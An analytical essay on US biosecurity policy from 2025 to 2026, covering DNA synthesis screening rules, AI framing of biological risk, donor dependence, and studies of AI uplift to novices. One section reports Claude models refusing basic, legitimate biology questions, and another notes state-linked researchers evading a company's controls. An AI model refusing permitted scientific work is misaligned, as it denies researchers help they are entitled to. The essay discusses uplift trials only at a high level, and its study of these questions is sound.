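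Revoking the order didn't cancel the framework, which was a separate document. *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had said that federally funded buyers would "likely be required" to check their suppliers from 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, the president's order on biological research gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

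Accounts differ on what the May order did to the requirement. Epstein and colleagues write that the order "countermanded" it. The notice on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page said only that departments would revise or replace the framework, which could mean that the old rules applied in the meantime. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026) describes uncertainty over implementation and enforcement. That uncertainty covered most of the market. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding.

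The replacement framework was due within 90 days, by 3 August 2025, but came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. By then the existing framework's second stage was also overdue. According to Cerles and colleagues, that stage would have cut the screening window from 200 nucleotides to 50 from 13 October 2026 and required suppliers to look for short pieces that a buyer could join together. 王 reports that the new policy takes effect in phases over 340 days. The shorter window may therefore apply in full about a year later than planned, and the purchasing rule nearly two and a half years later than planned.

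AI framing does not explain all of this, since a policy without it did no better. The May order also rescinded a 2024 policy on oversight of risky pathogen research, which had grown out of a long argument about gain-of-function experiments. According to *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, this happened one day before the policy was due to take effect. OSTP had 120 days to replace it, but the White House did not publish a new policy on high-risk research until July 2026, about ten months late. Any biosecurity rule that rested on Biden's authority was vulnerable in 2025, and the AI label made screening vulnerable a few months sooner.

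Staff cuts probably lengthened the delay. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that as many as 30 people worked on biological security in the White House at the end of Biden's term, and that at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full-time. Their replacements at various points included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. A White House official explained the delay differently, saying that the 2024 policy was inadequate and the administration was strengthening it. The November policy is stricter, but it's hard to see why that needed an extra 15 months.

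### Why screening survived

DNA screening outlasted Biden's AI order, and the usual explanation is that screening also had a national-security justification. A Republican White House could support controls on dangerous DNA without agreeing with Biden about AI.

That explanation is persuasive but incomplete, because other programmes with strong security justifications did badly in the same period. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the White House closed the National Security Council's health security unit. An analysis in Lawfare warned that changes at the Pentagon could end Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme that helps partner countries detect and contain biological threats. If a security justification were enough to protect a programme, both should have been safer than a rule about mail-order DNA.

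Cost probably explains some of the difference. Suppliers and their customers pay for most screening, so the administration could keep the policy without defending a large budget or payroll. This would also explain why the idea of screening survived while the people who worked on it lost their jobs.

In July 2025, *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Congress to put the funding condition into law to prevent "policy whiplash between administrations". ARI reasoned that suppliers will pay for screening much more readily if they expect the requirement to last than if the next president may drop it.

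### From "AI safety" to "AI security"

Governments have changed how they talk about AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Britain moved first, although Mehta and Hopkins describe it as following the American lead on the name.

Both changes probably raised the priority of AI-bio relative to other AI safety work. The British government said the renamed institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. The American centre also kept biosecurity among its priorities. Officials were dropping the parts of AI safety that critics considered political or vague, which did not include biological weapons.

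The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 shows how the new language worked. Its main title is *Winning the Race*, and most of it is about innovation, infrastructure and exports. The biosecurity section, which comes last, opens with the cures that AI could bring, then warns that AI could also help people make dangerous pathogens. The plan recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. It also calls for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and for the government to keep testing AI models for national-security risks.

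The first of these is essentially the funding condition from the order Trump had revoked six months earlier, with stronger enforcement. The justification had also changed less than the titles suggest, since OSTP wrote in 2024 that managing AI's risks would let the country "seize its benefits" in biology.

Supporters of the Senate screening bill adapted quickly by citing precedents from both parties. ARI (2026), a briefing for the bill, says that it builds on both Biden's AI order and Trump's order on biological research. The briefing also lists places where screening has appeared, including the AI Action Plan and the America First Agenda.

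But competitiveness has drawbacks as a justification. The stated purpose of a House subcommittee's January 2026 hearing on the plan was to inform legislation and promote American innovation and leadership (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). The only witness was the director of OSTP, whose office was by then five months late with the screening policy. Measures that help domestic industry can do well in this setting, but it is harder for those that slow research or require an international agreement, as nuclear advocates found when Washington turned against UN resolutions on military AI.

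### What Washington did, year by year

Mehta and Hopkins list 18 federal screening actions since 2022. Sorted by year below, they give a rough measure of official attention over time.

| Year | Federal screening actions | Titles that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, from September | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 2 |
| 2025 | 3 | 0 |
| 2026, to March | 1 | 0 |

Activity peaked in 2024. The three actions of 2025 all fell within four weeks in April and May, and the next on the list is the Senate bill of January 2026. No title mentions AI after the revocation, which may be because advocates and officials changed their language. But the sample is small. If the four AI titles were placed at random among the 18, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none fell in the last four.

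The list ends before AI came back into favour. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) described the administration's new interest in AI oversight as a "head-spinning policy pirouette" and attributed it mainly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. The executive order that followed on 2 June was mostly about cybersecurity, judging by the summary in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

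Biosecurity then benefited from a fear of hackers. The July policy on high-risk research calls for monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). By August, The Philadelphia Inquirer was reporting that OpenAI had held a series of briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies. It also reported plans for a new White House initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Advocates had little influence over the timing of these events, and they could lose the attention just as easily as they gained it.

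### The alarm of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, insiders at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the story spread far beyond the technology press. This was a good test of AI framing, because if public fear of AI turns into support for biosecurity, some of that support should have appeared in the following weeks.

Bettelheim and Owens (2026) wrote in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that warnings about AI were refocusing attention on dangerous biological experiments and the lack of safeguards. They also reported a new survey of more than 100 national-security experts, 70 per cent of whom thought AI was meaningfully raising the risk of a bioweapon or would do so within two to three years. Some of this attention was already building a week earlier, when Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reported one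 expert's warning of a "Mythos" moment for biology, meaning a model whose biological skills would shock officials as much as the Mythos model's hacking had.

A biosecurity bill, hearing or appropriation that began with the alarm is much harder to find. Both screening bills and the AI executives' letter came before it. OpenAI endorsed three biology bills later in September, but they were existing proposals. Neither screening bill had become law by mid-November, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative reviewed them.

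The November screening policy is the measure most likely to have been influenced by the warnings, since it came out about eight weeks after them. However, the White House had been working on it for more than a year, and it was already embarrassingly overdue. The warnings may have sped up publication a little, but the policy came without a matching budget for NIST. 王's account of the policy opens with growing worry that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create, although the order that required the policy was mainly about gain-of-function research. The AI framing had a clearer effect on how the press explained the policy than on the policy itself.

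The alarm may also have directed interest towards AI companies instead of biosecurity. When Bettelheim and Owens asked Tom Inglesby, who runs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, what should happen, he said the public needed to know that the government was reviewing the most powerful models for national-security risks. That is a sensible request, but it concerns AI policy rather than biosecurity. Someone frightened by a story about AI destroying humanity will probably want to restrain AI before considering biosecurity measures such as better hospital ventilation.

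Three months is a short time for Congress, and an election took up much of it. The September surge could still contribute to a hearing or spending bill in 2027. So far, it seems to have added media coverage to an official interest in AI-bio that had been growing since the spring.

### Donors whose money is in AI

Reliance on private funders also ties this work to the finances of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune supports Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and some of that could well go to biosecurity.

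Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5 per cent of its assets each year, or $500 million. If the shares lose 60 per cent of their value, its annual giving falls to $200 million, though the danger from pathogens hasn't changed. A foundation can keep its giving steadier by selling shares early, holding reserves or making grants that last several years.

Philanthropic funding has fallen before when the source of the money lost value. The FTX Future Fund, which had biological risk as one of its main interests, depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed with it in November 2022. Some of its grantees later had to return money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made a smaller cut that year after the stock market fell, reducing its planned support for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million.

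The larger risk for a biosecurity group that depends on the AI frame is that it could lose funding and political support at the same time. If AI progress disappointed investors, donors whose wealth is tied to AI would have less to give, and their stated reason for giving would look weaker. Legislators might also lose interest. A diversified foundation such as Hewlett could lose interest too, but it wouldn't become much poorer for the same reason.

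If an AI-assisted attack led to heavy restrictions on AI companies, the need for biosecurity would be obvious, but its newest donors would have less to give because their shares would be falling. Governments would probably spend more after the attack, too late to prevent it.

It is still reasonable to accept AI money. The boom in AI shares has enlarged biosecurity budgets, and avoiding AI donors does not guarantee stable funding. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, left the nuclear field because of a strategic review, while its endowment was intact. The sensible precaution is to spend volatile money on things that last, such as equipment and tested designs, and to set goals that would still make sense if interest in AI faded.

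In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the pandemic-prevention funder Sentinel Bio lists four conditions for its DNA screening work to succeed by 2030, and none mentions AI. One is that more than 80 per cent of companies supplying synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesis machines screen both orders and customers. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that only 15 per cent of DNA providers worldwide screen orders today, so much work remains whatever happens to AI.

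### How quickly COVID-19 faded

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, so it should have made a stronger case for pandemic preparedness than AI-bio warnings about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. It raised budgets for a while. The federal bodies involved in biodefence had a combined budget of over $20 billion in 2024, according to Leader's Edge (2025). But Congress never came close to providing the $88 billion over five years that President Biden requested for preparedness in 2022, when the pandemic was still killing thousands of Americans a month.

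Biodefence spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, with further cuts proposed, according to an analysis by the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, cited in the Philadelphia Inquirer. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, CGSR (2026), describes national policy two years earlier as having "a clear sense of direction and momentum" from the pandemic. By April 2026, according to the summary, policy was moving in an entirely different direction and the government was standing down several biosecurity institutions.

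Advice and coordination suffered before spending did. An opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026) reports that the federal biosecurity advisory board had only five of its 25 voting seats filled and had not met since November 2024. It also says that leaders of the National Institutes of Health were dropping biodefence and pandemic preparedness as a main focus. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* argued that the White House staff cuts served the president badly, especially after COVID-19.

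Downs's attention cycle predicts roughly this pattern, but boredom explains only part of it. The pandemic also left bitter arguments about lockdowns, vaccines and the origin of the virus, and many Republicans came to see the public-health agencies as part of the problem. A real catastrophe can lose its political force because people remember it differently. An AI-related disaster might also divide people, with some blaming the AI company and others blaming the government for failing to prepare.

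A law can preserve an office without keeping it staffed. Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute in December 2022, while the pandemic was still a political concern. The Trump administration removed all its staff anyway, then revived the office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. A law requiring private DNA sellers to screen would be more durable, because the companies' duty would continue even if the government stopped paying people to check.

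## Backlash when AI-bio warnings look exaggerated

Advocates who rely on AI framing can lose support when politics changes or when their own warnings look exaggerated. Suppose an expert says publicly that chatbots will soon let amateurs make biological weapons, and a published result later seems to contradict this. People who hear about the result will trust the expert less, and some may also distrust proposals that never depended on the claim.

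This last step isn't logical, since a chatbot's skill at virology has no bearing on whether hospitals need more masks. But legislators can't check every proposal, so they often judge proposals by who makes them. An advocate who has promoted masks mainly as a defence against chatbots has also encouraged legislators to connect the two.

### The warnings of 2023

Public concern about chatbots and bioweapons began with thin evidence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces it to a classroom exercise at MIT, in which chatbots took less than an hour to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways of getting them. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't measure uplift.

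Leaders of AI companies soon raised the concern in Washington. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, later collected their warnings in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for regulating models that could help create "novel biological agents". Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress that, without more guardrails, AI could within a few years "greatly widen the range of actors" capable of a large biological attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was milder, reporting that experts expected both benefits and "some biosecurity risks".

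Amodei's warning was a forecast about later models, so experiments on the chatbots of 2023 could not refute it. But people could easily mistake it for a claim about the chatbot they were already using.

### Two experiments that found little

In the summer of 2023, RAND ran the first large test, in which researchers played the attackers (Mouton, Lucas and Guest 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Twelve main teams of three people each planned a biological attack on paper in one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams had the internet plus one of two chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

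Eight specialists, half in biology and half in security, then scored every plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O). RAND combined the scores into a measure of viability:

V = √(B × O)

This formula scores lopsided plans lower than an ordinary average would, which makes sense because an attacker needs both biology and operations. A plan with excellent biology but very poor operations (B = 9, O = 1) scores 3 rather than 5.

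RAND found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a chatbot. It also added three teams with unusual mixes of experience, for a total of 15. One of them, whose members knew chatbots well but had no background in biology or operations, scored almost double the corresponding main teams. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than access to AI, and with only four internet-only teams, differences in membership could easily hide a moderate effect of AI.

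OpenAI published its own test the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of written answers by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and noted that having information isn't enough to build a weapon.

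Some critics thought OpenAI had been too cautious with its statistics. When researchers test many outcomes, one may look significant by chance, so they often apply a stricter threshold. Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that OpenAI's results would have been significant without the stricter threshold. The scoring could also understate what participants knew, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for getting the later ones right.

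People stated both results more strongly as they repeated them. Mouton and colleagues' finding was about planning attacks, and they wrote that they hadn't measured how far the chatbots were from being useful to an attacker. Walsh pointed out that RAND nevertheless announced a much broader claim, that chatbots don't increase the risk of an attack. Critics of regulation then quoted the broader claim.

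### Doubts about the claims, and about the people making them

In April 2024 ITIF argued that fears of AI-enabled bioweapons had not held up. It based this on RAND's study, OpenAI's study and a statement from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon. ITIF warned against premature regulation, arguing that if Congress had followed the 2023 advice to ban openly downloadable models, it would have held back innovation without dealing with the main biosecurity problems.

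ITIF was right that the evidence of the time didn't justify such a ban, but it went too far in presenting the question as settled, since two small studies of 2023 models provided little evidence about the models of 2025. ITIF also grouped the Nuclear Threat Initiative's cautious sentence with a claim that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", which exaggerated both how united the experts were in alarm and how dramatically they later retreated.

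By then Politico had given sceptics another reason for doubt. In October 2023 its reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing attention away from present harms and towards speculative catastrophes, and that this suited the large AI companies. In December Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and that RAND staff had helped write parts of President Biden's executive order on AI.

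Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and Congress has long hosted fellows funded by scientific societies. But a legislator who reads that one donor funds the researchers, the advocates and some of the staff giving advice may well wonder how many of their opinions are independent. Government scientists had suspicions too. In March 2024, Walsh noted reports that NIST employees were angry about the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about existential risk, to the agency's AI Safety Institute, and feared that his beliefs would compromise its objectivity.

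RAND's null result counts against the simplest version of this criticism. RAND published it only weeks after Politico's December article, even though it disappointed some people whose donor also supported RAND. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, publicised the result. The person who posted it had passed on the earlier warnings in a newsletter and thought it important to give the negative result the same attention.

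### What changed in 2025

*How to solve AI biosecurity* describes how quickly expert opinion moved. In December 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and several AI companies reviewed the literature and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. By April 2025, OpenAI was warning that its models were nearing its "high" risk threshold for biology.

That spring SecureBio and its partners released the Virology Capabilities Test, whose troubleshooting questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Chan and colleagues report that the best model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of the experts. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the result initially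 shocked his team, because they had designed the test to probe hands-on knowledge.

AI companies then acted on the possibility that their models were dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include filters on biological questions and tighter security against theft of the model. In July OpenAI applied comparable safeguards to ChatGPT Agent. Both companies called these measures a precaution, because they hadn't shown that their models seriously helped novices but couldn't rule it out. Anthropic's decision drew partly on its own trials with novices, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier trials of this type had used as few as eight to ten people.

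Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial on a wider range of problems. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult problems to solve on a computer, some taking up to 13 hours. People with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts' scores were available for four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The AI models alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were evidently not getting all the help available. Nine in ten participants said that safeguards had given them little trouble.

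The trial's participants knew whether they had AI, and ten people did most of the written and multiple-choice work, but these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. The null results of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how much current models can help someone working with information. They may have been accurate about GPT-4, but citing them today as evidence that chatbots add nothing to a search engine means relying on models from three years ago.

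### Advice and laboratory work

It is much less clear whether good advice leads to success in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this question, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants attempted tasks that model the laboratory work of producing a virus. The researchers had the models' safety filters turned off, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

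Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. As the trial went on, those with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Before the trial's results were known, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that novices would have success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Both predictions were far too high. In this case, at least, they also overestimated the effect of AI, which they expected to more than double novices' chances.

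But the result offers little reassurance, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

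Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out where things had gone wrong. One task began with choosing materials, which people can do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who reached that step, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them then succeeded at the task, so lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan. The success rate among those 29 is 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among the original 56.

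Bad advice from the AI models explains some failures that people had blamed on poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. That prediction comes from SecureBio and RAND, which both do a lot of work on this threat. Better plans might also only move the failures to a later stage.

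| Study | Models | Participants | Kind of work | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed, summer 2023 | 15 teams | Attack plans on paper | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 100 people | Written answers | Up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several from 2025 | 57 people | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
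| Hong and colleagues | Several, mid-2025 | 153 people | Laboratory tasks | 5.2 per cent finished, against 6.6 per cent without AI |

Chan and colleagues reach about the same conclusion in their review, that AI uplift exists but mainly affects digital work. They also caution against comparing effect sizes across such different studies. A physical trial with 2026 models and a higher baseline success rate would do more to settle the question than another benchmark. Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, devotes much of *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* to the gap between what benchmarks measure and actual risk.

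### The sceptics of 2026

Scepticism continued as the models improved, but the arguments changed. In 2024, critics mostly argued that chatbots only repeated what was already online. The better arguments now concern everything an attacker needs besides information.

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed practitioners with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. One reason is that pathogens make poor weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and would have trouble vaccinating their own side in secret. A bomb, a gun or a cyberattack suits nearly any practical goal better. AI makes some steps towards a bioweapon easier, but it also makes bombings and cyberattacks easier to plan, so it gives attackers little new reason to choose biology.

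This argument is convincing for people with ordinary political aims, but less reassuring about the few who want to kill as many people as possible, indiscriminately. Olvera accepts that the calculation could change if new kinds of attackers appear or if automated laboratories reduce the skill required.

Two experts whom Olvera consulted gave very different estimates of how many Americans already have the resources to misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone, and the other 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. Since specialists' estimates differ about a hundredfold before AI is considered, confident claims about its effect deserve caution, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

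Researchers outside biosecurity made a related point during the alarm of September 2026. IT之家's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, cites Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who has built DNA synthesizers and worked on engineering viruses. He said that anyone with a computer-generated design would still have to build the virus and then test at length whether it spreads and stays dangerous. Eric Xing, president of an AI university in Abu Dhabi, said more harshly that people who treat a blueprint as equivalent to a virus are either lying for attention or ignorant.

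Nearly all biosecurity specialists would agree that an attacker has to make the virus, which is why they want sellers to screen DNA orders. If Levskaya and Xing are right that making the virus is the hard part, that is a better reason to guard the supply of DNA than to worry about what chatbots tell people.

SecureBio's scientists think the sceptics rely too much on the difficulty of laboratory work. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills and that inexperience is a weak safeguard. Judging by their success rates, novices in the Cambridge trial found such work hard even in a fully equipped laboratory, but a few finished without AI, so the barrier isn't absolute.

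Most of the experts whom Transformer interviewed were more worried about trained people than about novices. A disgruntled virologist needs less help than an amateur and could make better use of it. Trials on novices don't measure that risk. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, too few to show whether lack of knowledge had stopped everyone else.

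Some distrust is now about motives as much as evidence. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wondered whether the September warnings were accurate, a way to promote AI before a share sale, or a distraction from AI's other problems, and guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. She then gave a balanced account of the biology. Her readers are the sort of people biosecurity needs as allies, and the article they read began with doubts about the people giving the warnings. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) also reported that quite a few scientists thought existing measures were sufficient.

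### Biologists whose questions are refused

AI warnings have also given biologists, whose support the field needs, a practical grievance, because safeguards often block their harmless questions too. The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) within a day of the model's launch in June 2026.

A researcher complained in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) that an earlier Claude model had refused to explain a basic genomics term, yet freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses in the same week. The researcher and a colleague then asked two Claude models and four leading openly downloadable models a question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while every other model answered. The colleague scored the best answers from the open models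 at 85 per cent and the answer from the older Claude Opus 5 at 75 per cent.

A test with one question and one judge proves little about answer quality, but it shows why scientists get annoyed. The safeguard stopped a legitimate user, who got a good answer elsewhere within minutes, and a determined attacker could do the same.

AI companies can reply that a blocked question matters little if the danger is serious, and that a safeguard still helps if it stops careless or impulsive people. They can also block fewer legitimate questions by checking who is asking. Anthropic has concluded that safe access will require signals from accounts and institutions that a user is legitimate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly recommends limiting the riskier functions of biological design tools to verified users. Until such systems work well, each needless refusal gives a biologist a personal reason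 to think the threat has been exaggerated.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Successful safeguards leave the same quiet as a danger that never existed, and a calculation shows how little that quiet proves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real. If it is, a serious attack has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding each year without safeguards, and safeguards cut this to 1 per cent. If it isn't, the chance is practically zero. With safeguards in place, a real danger would still produce ten quiet years in a row about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). After ten such years, Bayes' rule gives

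0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 per cent

After a quiet decade, a reasonable observer should have lowered their confidence in the warnings from 50 per cent to 47. Even with no safeguards, it would have fallen only to about 37 per cent. A quiet decade therefore doesn't prove that the warnings were exaggerated or that the advocates' programme worked.

A warning can look exaggerated afterwards because people prevented the harm or because the threat never materialised. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers before the year 2000. Little went wrong, and many people now remember the "millennium bug" as a hoax, though engineers had fixed many real faults. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Some of them developed a rare paralysing disorder, the government stopped the programme,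 and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. When they decided to act, officials could not have known that the alarm was false.

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure has the same ambiguity. The company reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved experiments to enhance dangerous viruses, according to Bettelheim and Owens. In one case, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help writing a grant application (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Associated Press).

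Anthropic may have hindered a weapons programme or a scientist looking for funding. The company acknowledged that intent is hard to determine. It said the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but that they showed state-linked researchers routinely evading its controls.

Journalists and commentators left out some of this caution. Ortutay's story opens with "bad actors", and Jetelina introduced the cases by saying that some people are already trying to use AI to do harm. That may be true, but Anthropic had not established it. The report also came at a bad time, two days after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over safety and while the company was preparing to sell shares. If the cases turn out to be ordinary research, critics will probably still blame Anthropic for the stronger claims others made.

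Advocates can protect themselves somewhat by making claims that people can check without waiting for an attack. If a forecast about a laboratory trial specifies a date, anyone can later see whether it was right. NIST plans to test DNA suppliers with disguised dangerous orders, which will show whether screening catches them. Advocates of a programme that also reduces ordinary illness can point to that benefit even in years without an attack.

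### Has any bill or budget been lost?

No public evidence shows that a biosecurity bill or budget has failed because AI-bio warnings looked exaggerated. The timing of some losses would roughly fit such a backlash, but other causes explain each of them better.

The Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 failed, as most bills do, and nobody appears to have cited RAND or OpenAI against it. Transformer reviewed the field early in 2026 and mentioned the lapse of the federal screening requirement and deep cuts to American health agencies, but didn't attribute either to disbelief in AI warnings.

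Mehta and Hopkins list more federal screening actions in 2024 than in any other year. The White House released its screening framework that April, the same month as ITIF's critique. This is evidence against the null results having damaged the wider field, since such damage should have slowed federal activity on screening after January 2024. Some of the work was already under way, so the comparison can't rule out a small effect, but it makes a large one unlikely.

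Some sceptics reject the claim about chatbots but still support the rest of the biosecurity agenda, sometimes with more enthusiasm. ITIF wanted the government to clarify and strengthen existing biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher who questions some of the alarm, told Transformer that "the vast majority" of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

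Proposals aimed at AI itself have been more exposed to backlash. In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund AI safety research, complaining that work in the field often lacked proper outside review. Politico reported that RAND was expected to receive funding. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes, including mass casualties from biological weapons. Opponents had called such dangers speculative, and Newsom objected that the bill wasn't based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do.

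Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the closest example of this backlash defeating a bill. But the bill regulated AI developers and faced strong opposition over its likely effects on start-ups and open models. Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier AI a year later, so even this setback was partial.

Smaller losses could have gone unrecorded. A congressional aide might drop a biosecurity provision from a draft because the senator is tired of hearing about AI, or a foundation might turn down a proposal because it seems too fashionable. Finding such cases would take interviews with staff and access to rejected applications, and nobody has published such a study.

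## How the frame can distort threat assessment

AI framing can also lead experts to misjudge the threat itself if funding for AI-related work determines which dangers they study. Even if each study is accurate, together they can give a skewed picture of the threat because few people had the money to study other dangers.

### How the loop would work

The loop would start with funders naming AI in their calls for proposals. One can check this by reading several years of calls and noting whether AI is a required subject, one option among several, or just a reason for urgency. The AI Safety Fund required AI as a subject in 2024. Coefficient Giving required it in 2026 for some kinds of work, but not for masks or air filters. Academic publishers also issue calls for papers. Frontiers, for example, issued one for a collection called *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*, with a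 deadline in February 2026.

Researchers would then turn to studying AI-related ways of causing an outbreak. The best evidence of this shift would be career changes, such as a specialist in sewage surveillance starting to test chatbots after winning a grant. Acknowledgements are weaker evidence. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) thanks Open Philanthropy for its support and states that the exercise on AI and biology "would not have been possible" without it. The money evidently made the exercise possible, but without it the researchers might not have studied something else instead.

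AI would then take up a growing share of the published evidence. That alone would be weak evidence that other threats were being neglected, since new money can add papers on AI without removing any others. A fall in the number of papers on laboratory accidents, natural outbreaks or state weapons programmes would be more worrying.

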